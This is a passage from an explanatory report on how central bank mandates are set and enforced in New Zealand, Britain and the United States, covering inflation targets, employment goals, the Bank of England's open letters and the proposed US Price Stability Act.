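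The bank's most damaging mistake of the decade was probably its use of an index that combined the exchange rate with short-term interest rates. It began to guide policy by this index in 1997, then underestimated the damage from the Asian financial crisis and two summers of drought. By its own later account, the way it used the index probably deepened the fall in output and made interest rates needlessly volatile. It dropped the index in March 1999. The agreement set no standard for output, so the Governor could not breach it by letting output fall. Later in 1999, an incoming Labour-led government added a clause directing the bank to avoid unnecessary instability in output, interest rates and the exchange rate.

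### Does a target that keeps changing still bind?

The minister and Governor signed 13 agreements between 1990 and early 2018. These were the main changes, along with the new remit of 2023:

| Date | Inflation target | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| March 1990 | 0–2%, by December 1992 | Listed shocks lead to a new target |
| 1996 | 0–3% | Price stability described as monetary policy's best contribution to growth and jobs |
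| 1999 | 0–3% | Bank to avoid unnecessary instability in output, interest rates and the exchange rate |
| 2002 | 1–3% | Target applies on average over the medium term, not to each year |
| 2012 | 1–3%, with a focus on 2% | Bank to have regard to the soundness of the financial system |
| March 2018 | 1–3%, with a focus on 2% | Bank to support maximum sustainable employment |
| December 2023 | 1–3%, with a focus on 2% | Employment goal removed |

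Governments also used the agreements to express wider hopes for the economy. The December 1999 version, which Scoop's *Policy Targets Agreement* reprints, states that stable prices let monetary policy make its "maximum contribution" to growth and employment. The one in the New Zealand Gazette's *Government Notices* (2009) refers to a growing, open and competitive economy. These passages made the bank's mandate sound broader without giving it another goal.

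McDermott and Williams, who both worked at the bank, acknowledge that its target has changed more often than most comparable central banks' targets, and that this could undermine public faith in it. They still defend the changes, arguing that the revisions formalized what the bank had learned and reflected what voters wanted.

The middle of the band rose from 1 per cent to 1.5 and then to 2, and no government lowered it. The theory of inflation bias predicts movement in this direction. Research at the bank found that firms' and households' long-run inflation expectations rose immediately after the 2002 change. The effect of the 1996 change was too small to distinguish from chance. For most of the period people expected inflation near the top of the band, which is why the 2012 agreement named 2 per cent explicitly.

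Yet the drift stopped at a figure that most rich countries now use. The Treasury's *Reserve Bank Act review* (2018) found that inflation had averaged close to 2 per cent over the previous decade, and that long-term expectations were at the midpoint of the target band. In 2008 oil prices pushed inflation well above the band while the bank was cutting interest rates by 5.75 percentage points in a year, but longer-term expectations stayed inside it. So the target constrained policy, though loosely. A minister who wanted more inflation had to get the Governor's signature on a public document, and in practice ministers asked for half a point at a time.

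### Adding employment and replacing the Governor with a committee

A new Labour-led government ordered a review of the Act in November 2017. The terms of reference allowed the Treasury to consider only options that included employment. The Treasury recommended ranking the goals, so that the bank would consider employment provided that prices stayed stable over the medium term. Cabinet preferred not to rank them. The Treasury's *Impact Summary* (2018) records that the bank was to pursue stable prices over the medium term "and" support maximum sustainable employment.

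Adrian Orr, the incoming Governor, signed an agreement along these lines on 26 March 2018, and Parliament amended the Act later that year. The government's announcement, published by Scoop as *Reserve Bank Act modernised to include focus on employment*, compared the new mandate to those of Australia, the United States and Norway. The Act's opening also changed, and by 2021 the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* began with the aim of promoting "the prosperity and well-being of New Zealanders".

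The employment goal had no numerical target. McDermott and Williams thought this was right, because a single indicator can mislead. For example, unemployment falls both when firms hire more people and when people give up looking for work, but the two cases call for different interest rates.

Supporters and critics agreed surprisingly closely about what the new goal would do. Good Returns' *No need to fear RBNZ's new PTA* reports Orr as saying that the bank had long taken employment into account, and that the agreement only required it to do so openly. The New Zealand Initiative, a think tank that opposed the amendment, objected that officials had made no case that the old Act had led the bank to neglect jobs. The Treasury argued that a later Governor could abandon the bank's flexible approach, since nothing in the old law required it.

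The switch to a committee probably mattered more for accountability, though it attracted less argument. From April 2019, seven people set interest rates, most of them bank staff and the rest outside experts. The Treasury cited evidence that committees make better decisions on average and guard against extreme views. But the 1989 Act had put one person in charge so that there would be someone to dismiss. The new committee aimed for consensus, and if it had to vote, the plan was to publish the result without saying how each member had voted. An outsider could therefore see that the committee had missed its target, but not which members had argued for a different rate.

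A remit also replaced the Policy Targets Agreement. The agreement had needed the Governor's signature, whereas the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *History of the Remit and policy targets agreement* describes the remit as setting out objectives that the minister has chosen. In 2021 the minister added an instruction about house prices to the remit.

### The repeal of December 2023

The National and ACT parties campaigned in 2023 on returning the bank to a single goal, and made the change within weeks of taking office. Clause 4 of the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Economic Objective) Amendment Bill* removed the employment goal and left only price stability over the medium term. The government noted in a statement carried by Scoop that inflation had been outside the target range for two and a half years. The new remit, which took effect on 20 December, still listed avoiding unnecessary volatility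 in employment as a lesser consideration for the committee.

Officials had advised against changing the law. The Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2023) compared three ways to put price stability first. Parliament could amend the Act, the minister could issue a new remit that ranked the goals, or the government could suspend the employment goal for up to a year by Order in Council. The Treasury preferred the remit because it thought this would send a clear enough signal, and that changing the Act could make further changes easier.

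Its comments on the third option show how people viewed the override after three decades without use. Bankers and the Reserve Bank warned that markets could react badly to an Order in Council, because investors saw it as an emergency power and its use would remind them how easily a government could set aside the bank's goal. Douglas had wanted publicity to deter ministers from using the override, and this evidence suggests that it did.

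The Reserve Bank of New Zealand did not resist the repeal. Its chair, Neil Quigley, said in *Monetary Policy Remit Amended* that the new remit was consistent with the bank's past advice. Earlier in 2023, the bank had recommended ranking the two goals, with price stability first.

### Did the second goal change any decisions?

The bank reviewed its own record in 2022 and concluded that its two goals "have not been in conflict". When inflation looked weak, employment was not above its sustainable maximum, so low interest rates served both goals. When inflation was strong, employment was above the maximum, so higher rates served both. The Treasury relied on this review when it wrote in 2023 that the dual mandate had made no material difference to decisions.

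This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the bank was judging itself and relied partly on its own estimate of maximum sustainable employment, which no outside body measures. Economists usually estimate that level partly from how fast wages and prices are rising. A central bank that does this will tend to find employment too high whenever inflation is high, and will rarely see a conflict between its goals even where one exists. Even if both goals required the same policy, the bank could still have responded late, and critics of its record on the inflation of 2021 to 2023 have focused on timing.

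Still, the conclusion is plausible. The two goals should conflict mainly after a supply shock, and the bank had already spent years steadying output and employment under its old single goal. Nobody has identified a decision that the committee would have made differently without the employment goal, and the government did not try to identify one when it repealed that goal.

The Treasury's other argument for repeal was that markets might take the employment goal as a sign that the bank cared less about inflation, which would raise inflation expectations. It had given this warning in 2018 and repeated it in the 2023 statement, but the statement included no measurement of whether expectations had moved.

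A supply shock came in 2026, after the repeal, when war between the United States and Iran raised fuel prices and slowed New Zealand's recovery. In the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *OCR increased to 2.50% to return inflation to 2%* (2026), the committee estimated that inflation had peaked at 3.9 per cent in the June quarter. It raised its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point in July and planned to bring inflation back to around 2 per cent over the following year "without causing unnecessary economic instability". It tightened policy again in September, when Central Banking's *New Zealand tightens policy as inflation remains above target* (2026) reported that the bank considered growth "lacklustre". A committee with two goals could have made the same decisions and justified them in nearly the same words.

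### What has changed since

The remit of December 2023 was still in force in the middle of 2026, but the minister and the committee changed the committee's charter, which covers how it works and communicates. According to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Enhanced Monetary Policy Committee transparency changes announced* (2026), the bank now publishes how each member voted, and the committee intends to name members who differ on important judgements even when they agree on the rate. The New Zealand Government's *Reserve Bank transparency increasing* (2026) adds that the committee will report to the minister on the effects after a year. Outsiders can again connect a decision to a person, as they could before the move to a committee, although they now have seven people to follow instead of one.

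The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, thinks that New Zealand now changes the rules too often. In its 2026 survey, according to The Business Times' *RBNZ’s frequent remit adjustments risk policy error, OECD warns* (2026), it listed the employment goal and the housing instruction, both added and later removed, and the new committee. The OECD warned that officials adjusting to new instructions during an energy shock are more likely to make mistakes, and urged the government to leave the mandate alone for a full five-year cycle.

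The single target may not last, and the bank's goal could change for a third time in under a decade. *Winston Peters may seek to regurgitate monetary policy 'dead rat'* (interest.co.nz, 2026) reports that the leader of New Zealand First favoured bringing back the employment goal. His party was in government when the inflation target band widened in 1996, when employment entered the mandate in 2018 and when it left in 2023. Labour also promised to restore the goal, according to *Labour promises return to dual RBNZ monetary policy mandate* (interest.co.nz, 2026). *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026) reports that the election of 7 November left the governing coalition, which includes New Zealand First, one seat short of a majority. The parties had not begun formal negotiations when the final results came out on 27 November.

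## How do the Bank of England's yearly remit and open letters work?

Parliament has made price stability the Bank of England's goal, and the Chancellor sets the inflation target in a yearly remit. The Chancellor does this alone, whereas for almost three decades New Zealand's finance minister needed the Governor's signature to set a target. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee then chooses the interest rate to meet the target. The committee has nine members, five from the Bank and four from outside, with one vote each. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Governor must explain why in an open letter to the Chancellor, who replies.

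The Bank of England told MPs that open letters are relatively uncommon abroad and that other countries review their remits perhaps every five years, according to ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026).

### Three centuries without a written goal

Parliament created the Bank in 1694 as a private company to raise money for a war against France. Its charter gave it the vague aim of promoting the public good and let it do almost anything a private person could. The Act that nationalised it in 1946 did not define its purpose.

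Bank officials liked this. Salib and Ghazaleh quote George Blunden, a former deputy governor, who told MPs in 1993 that the Bank was "the most independent" of central banks because laws set out what the others could and could not do. The claim was odd, since the Chancellor decided interest rates at the time, but Blunden thought that a written role would take away the autonomy the Bank had. He was also cautious for a more democratic reason, believing that a central bank should take charge of the currency only in a society that generally wanted stable prices.

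Bank officials were still wary of statutory goals in May 1997, after the government had announced that the Bank would get them. Eddie George, then Governor, told its directors that the Bank had always found it "quite comfortable" to have none. He worried that a tight definition would stop the Bank from doing something it had not yet thought of, and wanted the law to specify as little as possible. The officials' preference for hardly any mandate differed from Walsh's expectation that central bankers would ask for a narrow one.

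### The announcement of May 1997

Britain had an inflation target before it had an independent central bank. The Chancellor adopted one in 1992, after the pound was forced out of the European system of fixed exchange rates, but still set interest rates himself, taking advice from the Governor at regular meetings. In the months before the May 1997 election, Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor, repeatedly rejected Governor Eddie George's advice to raise rates.

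Labour's manifesto promised to free monetary policy from short-term political manipulation, but the party did not campaign on independence for the Bank. Ed Balls, Gordon Brown's economic adviser, later said Labour feared its opponents would say that a vote for Labour was a vote for higher interest rates. Balls spent the last two days of the campaign drafting a letter to the Governor. Brown sent it on 6 May, within days of becoming Chancellor.

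The letter set out the Bank's goals in one sentence, which went into the statute almost unchanged. Brown had wanted goals "exactly the same as the Fed", but he borrowed the European wording instead, partly because Britain might still have joined the euro, which required its laws to match.

### Sections 10 to 12 of the 1998 Act

The *Bank of England Act 1998* sets up most of this arrangement in three short sections. Section 10 adds the words "except in relation to monetary policy" to the 1946 law that let the Treasury give the Bank directions. No government had ever used that power. The historian Harold James, whom Salib and Ghazaleh quote, compared the power to a nuclear weapon, a deterrent too terrifying to use. Bank officials believed that a Governor who received a direction would have to resign.

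The Act does not define "monetary policy". Conservative MPs warned that the Chancellor and the Bank might disagree about what the term covered, and that a judge might have to decide. One predicted "a frightful mess". The minister replied that no precise definition was possible and that the law had to allow for change. The Bank has since used that flexibility to buy government bonds on a large scale, which few people had in mind in 1998.

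Section 11 contains the Bank's two goals, with price stability ranked first.

Section 12 lets the Treasury define both goals. The Treasury must tell the Bank, in a written notice, what price stability "is to be taken to consist of" and what the government's economic policy is. It had to issue the first notice within seven days of the Act coming into force, and must issue a new one at least once every 12 months. It must publish each notice and lay a copy before Parliament, but MPs do not vote on it.

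### The power to overrule the Bank

Another section of the Act lets the Treasury take back control of monetary policy. The Treasury can give the Bank orders, after consulting the Governor, if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the order within 28 days, and it lapses after three months. While it is in force, the Bank's monetary policy goals are suspended. No Chancellor used this power even in the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic.

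The safeguards are oddly uneven. A Chancellor needs the consent of both Houses to overrule the Bank for three months, but can raise the inflation target to 4 per cent just by writing a letter, even though the effects could last for years. The restraint on raising the target is mainly publicity, as in Walsh's account of contracts. Investors would see the new figure at once and demand higher interest on government debt.

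### From 2.5 per cent to 2 per cent

The target has changed less than this freedom allows. The dates below come from *The MPC's remit and trade-off management* (Harrison and Waldron, 2026), an article by two of the Bank's staff.

| From | Inflation target | Price index | Who set interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | 1–4% | Retail prices, without mortgage interest | The Chancellor |
| June 1995 | 2.5% | Retail prices, without mortgage interest | The Chancellor |
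| May 1997 | 2.5% | Retail prices, without mortgage interest | The Bank |
| 2004, after an announcement in 2003 | 2% | Consumer Prices Index | The Bank |

The older index left out mortgage interest, so higher interest rates did not push up Britain's measured inflation as they had New Zealand's. The Consumer Prices Index usually shows lower inflation than the older index, so lowering the target from 2.5 to 2 per cent did not make it stricter.

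The target is symmetric, meaning that inflation of 1 per cent is as much a miss as inflation of 3 per cent. In 1992, by contrast, the government's long-term aim was inflation of "2 per cent or less". A ceiling like that gives a cautious committee reason to aim well below it, because the committee faces blame for overshooting but not for the jobs lost by undershooting. A symmetric target removes that reason. The rule on letters is also symmetric. When inflation fell to 0.2 per cent in August 2020, during the pandemic, the Governor had to explain why it was so low. The Chancellor agreed with his explanation in HM Treasury's *Letter from the Chancellor of the Exchequer to the Governor* (2020).

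The latest remit, from John Healey in October 2026, kept the target at 2 per cent, according to ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target* (2026).

### The letter of April 2026

On 22 April 2026, the Office for National Statistics, which compiles the price index independently of the Bank, reported inflation of 3.3 per cent for March. The figure was above 3 per cent, so the Governor, Andrew Bailey, had to write to the Chancellor.

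Bailey did not have to write his letter that day, because a letter normally appears with the minutes of the committee's next meeting. *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* (Reeves, 2024) explains that this gives the committee time to decide how it will bring inflation back to target. Bailey's letter came out on 30 April.

The remit requires each letter to cover five points. The first is the outlook for inflation and the reasons for the miss. On this point, the Bank of England (2026) noted that increases in domestic prices and wages were still slowing in February. The second is what the committee is doing about the miss. The committee had just voted eight to one to leave its interest rate at 3.75 per cent (Ormerod, 2026, *It's not the Bank of England's job to support the Chancellor*).

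Third, the remit sets no limit on how long the return to target should take, so the committee chooses the deadline and then reports it. The Bank published three scenarios for inflation, based mainly on different oil prices. In all three, inflation stayed above target through 2027, and in the worst it was still too high in 2028. Ormerod, an economist who thought rates should rise at once to 5 per cent, objected that it was very generous to call such a long period the "medium term".

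The fourth point is the trade-off the committee has made between inflation and output, which is the weight λ from the model of the cost shock. The remit does not fix λ, and Harrison and Waldron describe the remit as an "incomplete contract". Its warning against causing "undesirable volatility in output" implies that λ is above zero, but the rest is left to the committee. They argue that the letter and the reply can expose the committee's implied choice of λ to public scrutiny. This is only partly true, because the Governor can describe the balance in words without giving a figure, and nobody can observe how far output is from its normal level. Harrison and Waldron note that estimates of that gap can change a great deal in later years.

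Finally, the Governor must explain how the committee's approach meets the government's objectives for monetary policy.

The Chancellor is supposed to confirm in the reply whether the committee has struck the right balance. The April reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), had the same date as Bailey's letter, which suggests that the Treasury knew beforehand what he would write. In it, the Chancellor acknowledged the Bank's forecast that inflation would dip to 3.1 per cent and return to 3.3 per cent by the third quarter, because the war in Iran had raised energy costs.

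If inflation is still more than a point from target three months later, the Governor must write again.

### Fifteen exchanges in under five years

The letters were part of the system from 1997, but no Governor had to write one until 2007, when inflation reached 3.1 per cent. Economists had expected them much sooner. In 1998 Charlie Bean, who later became a deputy governor, estimated that inflation would be more than a point from target perhaps 40 to 60 per cent of the time. But City A.M.'s *Bank of England needs 'pruning' to deliver* cites a House of Lords committee's finding that inflation was within a point of target 87 per cent of the time between 1997 and 2021.

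Letters then became frequent. In March 2023, the Chancellor described that month's exchange as the seventh in a row, in a reply reprinted in Energy EXCH's *Letter from the Governor to the Chancellor*. Another exchange followed in June, according to the Bank of England's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor* (2023). Metals Mine's *UK BOE Inflation Letter*, a calendar for traders, lists seven more by the end of April 2026. That makes 15 exchanges since September 2021, including three in 2025 and one in the first four months of 2026.

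The main strength of the open letter requirement is that the Bank cannot easily avoid it. The remit names the inflation index, so the Bank cannot choose a more favourable one, as New Zealand's central bank did in 1995. The statistics office overstated inflation for April 2025 by 0.1 percentage points, but HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2025), the Chancellor's reply to the Bank, noted that the corrected figure would still have required a letter.

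The letters also leave a dated record of the Bank's forecasts, which outsiders can compare with later inflation. In September 2021, when inflation had just jumped from 2 to 3.2 per cent, the committee's central forecast was that inflation would rise temporarily and return to around 2 per cent in the medium term. The Chancellor repeated the forecast in his reply, HM Treasury's *Letter from the Chancellor of the Exchequer to the Governor* (2021). By July 2022 inflation was 10.1 per cent, according to HM Treasury (2022), which published a later exchange of letters.

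But the letter adds little information, because under the remit the committee must already cover the same five points in its ordinary publications whenever they are relevant. It does add a forum in Bovens's sense, a named recipient who has to answer.

The Chancellor, who receives the letters, is not a very demanding reader. The Chancellor agreed with the Bank's assessment in 2020 and welcomed its plans in 2021. In September 2025, with inflation at 3.8 per cent, the Chancellor acknowledged the reasons for the rise, welcomed the progress since the earlier peak, and noted that lower interest rates had made mortgages cheaper (HM Treasury, 2025). A Chancellor gains politically from cheaper mortgages, so she is poorly placed to tell the Bank that it cut rates too soon. Governors are also supposed to copy their letters to the chair of the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who have less reason to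 avoid criticising the Bank.

A Governor faces no penalty under the remit for having to write letters, however many there are. Mervyn King wrote the first in 2007, and the government gave him a second term the following year. Bailey was Governor for all 15 of the recent exchanges and still held the job when Healey sent him the October remit. Traders now look up the dates of the letters in a calendar, as they do for any other economic release.

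This does not prove that the letters have failed. They would have been routine from the start if Bean had been right, and a Governor who has to write one because oil prices have risen does not deserve dismissal. But a letter that follows bad luck looks much like one that follows bad judgement, and the Chancellor's reply does little to distinguish them. The procedure reliably makes the Bank explain itself, but as a penalty it depends on embarrassment, which probably fades after many letters.

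UA.News' *Bank of England defends its independence ahead of parliamentary review* reports that the Bank is considering publishing a strategy for how it responds to shocks and missed targets. MPs could then test the explanation in each letter against what the Bank had said in advance.

### What a Chancellor can put in the remit

The case for a yearly remit is that it is democratic, since voters can change the government and the new Chancellor can change the inflation target without waiting for an Act of Parliament. It also prevents officials from choosing the standard by which others judge them. George told a House of Lords committee that the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee preferred the government to set the target.

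A yearly letter also lets governments learn from experience. In 2013 the Treasury added a passage on exceptionally large or long-lasting shocks, accepting that they give the committee a harder choice between returning inflation to target quickly and protecting output. The Treasury also allowed the committee to miss the target temporarily if hitting it would make the financial system more fragile. Parliament did not have to amend the 1998 Act for these changes. In his 2026 speech *Remaining anchored*, Bailey said that the remit now has much in common with a dual mandate.

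The objection is that a minister can just as easily add other aims to the remit. Chancellors have not changed the 2 per cent figure, and much of the surrounding text stays the same when the governing party changes. Hunt (2023), in *Monetary policy remit*, and his Labour successor Reeves both called price and financial stability "essential pre-requisites" for their economic objective. But the section on the government's economic policy can cover almost anything. In 2024 Reeves included industrial strategy, the move to a net zero economy and the international competitiveness of the financial services industry.

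None of these has a numerical target, so nobody can tell whether the committee has supported them enough. Taylor, a member of the committee, raised the same difficulty about more familiar goals in *Getting the right directions*. He asked what counts as "low" unemployment, and whether growth can be too high if it brings instability.

The extra aims probably have little effect on interest rates, because they rank below price stability and a committee that sets one rate for the whole country can do little for a particular industry. They matter more to the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which protects the stability of the financial system and has more tools. That committee gets its own yearly letter, and Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026) describes the one Healey sent in October. He asked the committee to consider how its rules could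 help more people buy homes, and wanted reforms to bank capital requirements as quickly as possible. He also asked it to consider the risks from frontier AI models and from borrowing to fund AI investment. Financial stability still came first, but the committee has no equivalent of the 2 per cent target to cite when it refuses a minister's request.

In 2023 the Lords committee counted 31 matters that the Bank as a whole had to "have regard to" or "consider". It urged the Treasury to shorten the list and Parliament to review the Bank's remit and operations every five years. In a Lords debate on the findings, which Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report)* (2024) records, one speaker opposed closer supervision by Parliament. The speaker argued that managing the relationship with the Bank is the government's job, and that Parliament should judge how well the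 government does it.

That works only if MPs pay attention to a document they never vote on. A yearly vote would make them pay attention, but it would also reopen the 2 per cent target every year, making the target harder for firms and workers to rely on. A review every five years would reduce that risk, though a Chancellor could still add to the list between reviews.

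## Is the Federal Reserve harder to hold to account because it has two goals?

In Britain the Chancellor sets the inflation target that defines "price stability". In the United States the Federal Reserve sets its own, and also decides what counts as maximum employment. Congress gave the Fed three goals in 1977 and did not rank them. Republicans in the House of Representatives now want to remove one, partly to make the Fed easier to judge. That would probably help a little, but the Fed would still choose its own inflation target, which is at least as large a problem for accountability as the extra goal.

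### How three goals became law

Steelman (2011), in *The Federal Reserve's "Dual Mandate"*, traces the idea of several goals back to at least the 1940s and notes that the emphasis among them has shifted over time. An early step was the Employment Act of 1946, in which Congress, with the Great Depression in mind, declared that federal policy should promote "maximum employment, production, and purchasing power" (Federal Reserve History, *Federal Reserve Reform Act of 1977*). This goal applied to the government as a whole.

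Senator Hubert Humphrey later complained that officials had from time to time "conveniently ignored" the 1946 law. According to Federal Reserve History's *Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978 (Humphrey-Hawkins)*, he wanted more explicit employment goals and wanted the government to provide jobs if the economy fell short of them. He also wanted the president to send the Fed recommendations on monetary policy, and the Fed's Board of Governors to explain any departure from them within fifteen days. Neither proposal passed. The fifteen-day rule resembled the Bank of England's open letter, except that the Fed would have had to explain a disagreement with the president rather than a missed target.

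The law that Congress did pass in 1977 is a single sentence, reproduced in the U.S. Code as *Maintenance of long run growth of monetary and credit aggregates*. It requires the Fed to keep money and credit growing in line with the economy's long-run capacity to produce, in order to promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". It gives no figure for any of these goals or for the growth rate of money.

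A second law, known as Humphrey-Hawkins after its sponsors, followed in 1978. Pollock (2025), in *How Congress Should Oversee the Federal Reserve's Mandates*, told a House task force that both laws require the Fed to report to Congress, and that the Democratic majorities behind them wanted to make it more accountable. Pollock, a former Treasury official at the free-market Mises Institute, thought the reports had perhaps not achieved what the lawmakers hoped.

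Most people forget the Fed's third goal, moderate long-term interest rates. Pollock calls it "a dead letter", and the Fed seldom mentions it. This neglect is excusable because lenders charge more for long loans when they expect high inflation, so a central bank that keeps prices stable will usually get moderate long-term rates as well.

Still, the Fed's forgotten third goal, moderate long-term interest rates, can come back into use. In September 2025 Donald Trump was pressing for much lower interest rates and had nominated to the Fed's board his economic adviser Stephen Miran, who also favoured lower rates. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans push to revamp Federal Reserve mandate* reports that Miran listed all three goals at his confirmation hearing and said that Congress had "wisely" set them. The third goal is a poor argument for cutting short-term rates, because a cut that made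 investors fear inflation could push long-term rates up. But because nobody has measured this goal or ranked it against the others, anyone who wants a different policy can cite it as a legal basis.

### The Fed supplies the numbers

The Fed had no official inflation target for 35 years after the 1977 law. In 2012, under Ben Bernanke, its rate-setting committee published a statement of its longer-run goals that defined stable prices as inflation of 2 per cent a year, measured by a government index of the prices of what households consume. American Action Forum's *Testimony on the Federal Reserve’s Dual Mandate*, by the think tank's president, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, quotes the committee's reasoning that monetary policy is the main influence on inflation over the longer run, so the committee "has the ability to specify a longer-run goal for inflation". The committee set no figure for employment,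 which depends largely on things other than monetary policy.

This explains why the Fed can hit an inflation target, but not why the Fed, rather than Congress, should choose it. Pollock points out that the law sets a goal of "stable prices", while prices rising by 2 per cent a year will be almost five times as high after 80 years. The 1978 law suggested zero inflation as a long-term goal, and Alan Greenspan, who ran the Fed before Bernanke, thought the right target was "Zero, properly measured".

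Pollock would require Congress to approve any long-term inflation target. Congress might choose a range of zero to 2 per cent, choose a long-run average of zero, or keep 2 per cent. He says other countries already require the government and the central bank to agree on the figure. Canada and Australia do, but the ECB chose its own target.

The Fed has even more freedom over employment. Wang (2025) told the same task force that the Fed decides what level of unemployment counts as full employment, and that it could permit significant job losses if it came to think that level was higher. If unemployment is 4.3 per cent and the Fed believes the sustainable rate is 4 per cent, it has a reason to cut interest rates. If it believes the sustainable rate is 4.5 per cent, it has a reason to raise them, because employment is already above its maximum. An outside economist can dispute the Fed's estimate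 but can't prove that the Fed has missed its goal.

The Fed loosened the inflation standard in August 2020. After years in which inflation had mostly been a little low, the Fed said it would let inflation run "moderately above 2 percent for some time" to make up for periods "running persistently below 2 percent". French Hill, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, quoted these words to Warsh in July 2026. The committee's *Reform is the Mechanism* reprints his remarks.

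The change made the target much harder to check. After four years of 1.5 per cent inflation, prices are about 2 per cent lower than they would have been with steady 2 per cent inflation. The Fed could make up the gap with four years at 2.5 per cent, two years at 3 per cent or, if 4 per cent counts as "moderately above", one year at 4 per cent. The Fed didn't specify how far inflation could rise or for how long, and the size of the gap depends on the starting year. When inflation began to climb in the spring of 2021, officials could at first treat the overshoot as something they had promised.

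Hill blames the 2020 framework, along with government spending and the Fed's slow response, for the inflation that followed. The Fed abandoned the framework in 2025, after a strategy review it had announced in November 2024.

The Fed currently describes maximum employment as the highest level that the economy can sustain "in a context of price stability" (quoted in Hill, 2026, *Inflation Is Stealing from Americans, but the Price Stability Act Can Help*). Congress put the two goals side by side, but this wording makes price stability a condition of maximum employment. A Fed that reads its mandate this way will seldom find the goals in conflict, for the same reason as New Zealand's central bank.

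Congress did not vote on the 2012 statement or on either revision. The Fed therefore wrote a good part of the standard Congress judges it by, and revised it twice in 13 years. Orphanides (2024), a former governor of Cyprus's central bank, puts much of the blame on the law. He calls the mandate "muddled" and says the Fed cannot attain all three of its goals at once, so it has to interpret them before it can adopt any strategy.

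The Fed's freedom has limits, though. It published the 2 per cent figure in advance, another government agency compiles the index, and neither revision changed the number. If the Fed raised it to 3 per cent now, after years of inflation above target, it would seem to be trying to escape blame. The Fed has no published figure for employment that would limit it in the same way.

### The case for striking out "maximum employment"

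Hill introduced the Price Stability Act in September 2025. Members of Congress had introduced versions of it several times before, but this time the sponsor chaired the committee that would consider it. The next day, a task force of that committee held the hearing at which Pollock and Holtz-Eakin testified. The hearing's title, *Less Mandates. More Independence* (House Financial Services Committee, 2025), strongly suggested that the majority favored a narrower mandate.

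The committee approved the bill by 30 votes to 21 on 13 May 2026, according to LegiList's tracking page, *Price Stability Act of 2025*. The U.S. Congress's official record, *Price Stability Act of 2026* (2026), shows that the committee reported the bill to the full House, with an amendment, on 24 June. The mandate had not changed by 28 October, when the Fed's Chairman still cited both goals to explain an interest-rate decision.

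Hill's main argument is that the maximum employment goal is "unachievable" and distracts the Fed from inflation, because the Fed itself admits that it can neither directly measure maximum employment nor do much to determine it. This goes too far, because an economy in a deep recession is clearly below the maximum, even if nobody knows exactly what it is, and the Fed can help raise employment then.

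A better version of the argument concerns blame. Jiri Jonas writes that an institution can answer only for goals whose achievement it can reasonably control. Employment depends on technology, consumer tastes, taxes and much else, as Hill says, so a Fed chairman can nearly always name another cause of a bad result. But much the same is true of inflation over a year or two. Hill himself says that inflation has many causes and that the Fed controls only monetary policy, according to the House Financial Services Committee's account of the July hearing, *Full Committee Hosts Federal Reserve Chairman Warsh for Hearing*. Over longer periods, though, the Fed can determine average inflation but not average employment.

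Holtz-Eakin argues that if the Fed had a single goal, Congress could much more easily tell whether it was performing well. He also expects less political interference, because a president could no longer push the Fed to favour one goal over the other.

He cites recent history as evidence. When the Fed raised rates in 2022, it concentrated almost entirely on inflation. Consumer price inflation fell to 3.1 per cent by January 2024, while unemployment stayed at or below 4 per cent. In 2024 the Fed turned back to jobs and prepared to cut rates. Inflation reached a low of 2.3 per cent in April 2025 and then crept back towards 3 per cent, but employment did not improve notably.

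This is weak evidence for changing the law. The Fed had the same mandate in 2022 as in 2024, so the first half of the story shows that a bank with two goals can put prices first when it needs to. In the second half, new tariffs were raising prices, and nobody knows what would have happened to unemployment if rates had stayed high.

Holtz-Eakin's one serious doubt about his own proposal is that people care about jobs as well as prices, and might support the Fed less if they thought it cared only about inflation.

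### What the bill would leave alone

The U.S. Congress' *Price Stability Act of 2025* (2025), as Hill introduced it, only deletes "maximum employment" from the 1977 sentence. The Fed would still have two goals, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The sponsors nonetheless describe the result as a "single price stability mandate" in the House Financial Services Committee's *Chairman Hill Reintroduces Bill to Focus Federal Reserve Solely on Curbing Inflation*. If the aim is to stop politicians playing one goal off against another, keeping the interest-rate goal is odd, because Miran had just cited it.

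The introduced bill doesn't contain an inflation figure either. The Fed would keep choosing its own and could repeat its 2020 change without anyone's approval. *Changing the Federal Reserve's Mandate*, an earlier Congressional Research Service analysis, set out three options: Congress could require an inflation target, the Fed could adopt one voluntarily, or Congress could adopt a single goal with no target. Pollock's requirement for congressional approval would take the choice of target away from the Fed, and Congress could enact it while keeping both main goals.

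Hill says his bill would bring the United States closer to the Bank of England and the ECB. The bill would give the Federal Reserve a narrower mandate than either bank has, because it includes no secondary duty like theirs.

The bill would still leave the Fed with more than one job. Pollock counts eight mandates, including supplying money in a panic, financing the government and regulating banks to keep the financial system stable, so removing employment would leave seven.

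Holtz-Eakin would prefer that the Fed target the level of prices rather than the inflation rate. Suppose prices are meant to rise by 2 per cent a year but rise by 4 per cent one year. An inflation target only requires the bank to get inflation back to 2 per cent the next year, while a price-level target requires it to return prices to their original path, which would take a year of roughly zero inflation. This would make it a good deal easier for Congress to hold the Fed to account, because past mistakes would count against the Fed until it had corrected them. But the correction might require a recession, and Holtz-Eakin acknowledges that such targets are untested.

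### The case for keeping both goals

Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, led part of the opposition when the committee considered the bill in May. In *Pressley Slams Republican Bill that Ignores Unemployment Crisis* (Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley, 2026), she called the Fed the only independent agency that works to improve employment. She cited unemployment rates of 4.3 per cent overall and 7.3 per cent among Black workers as reasons for the Fed to do more.

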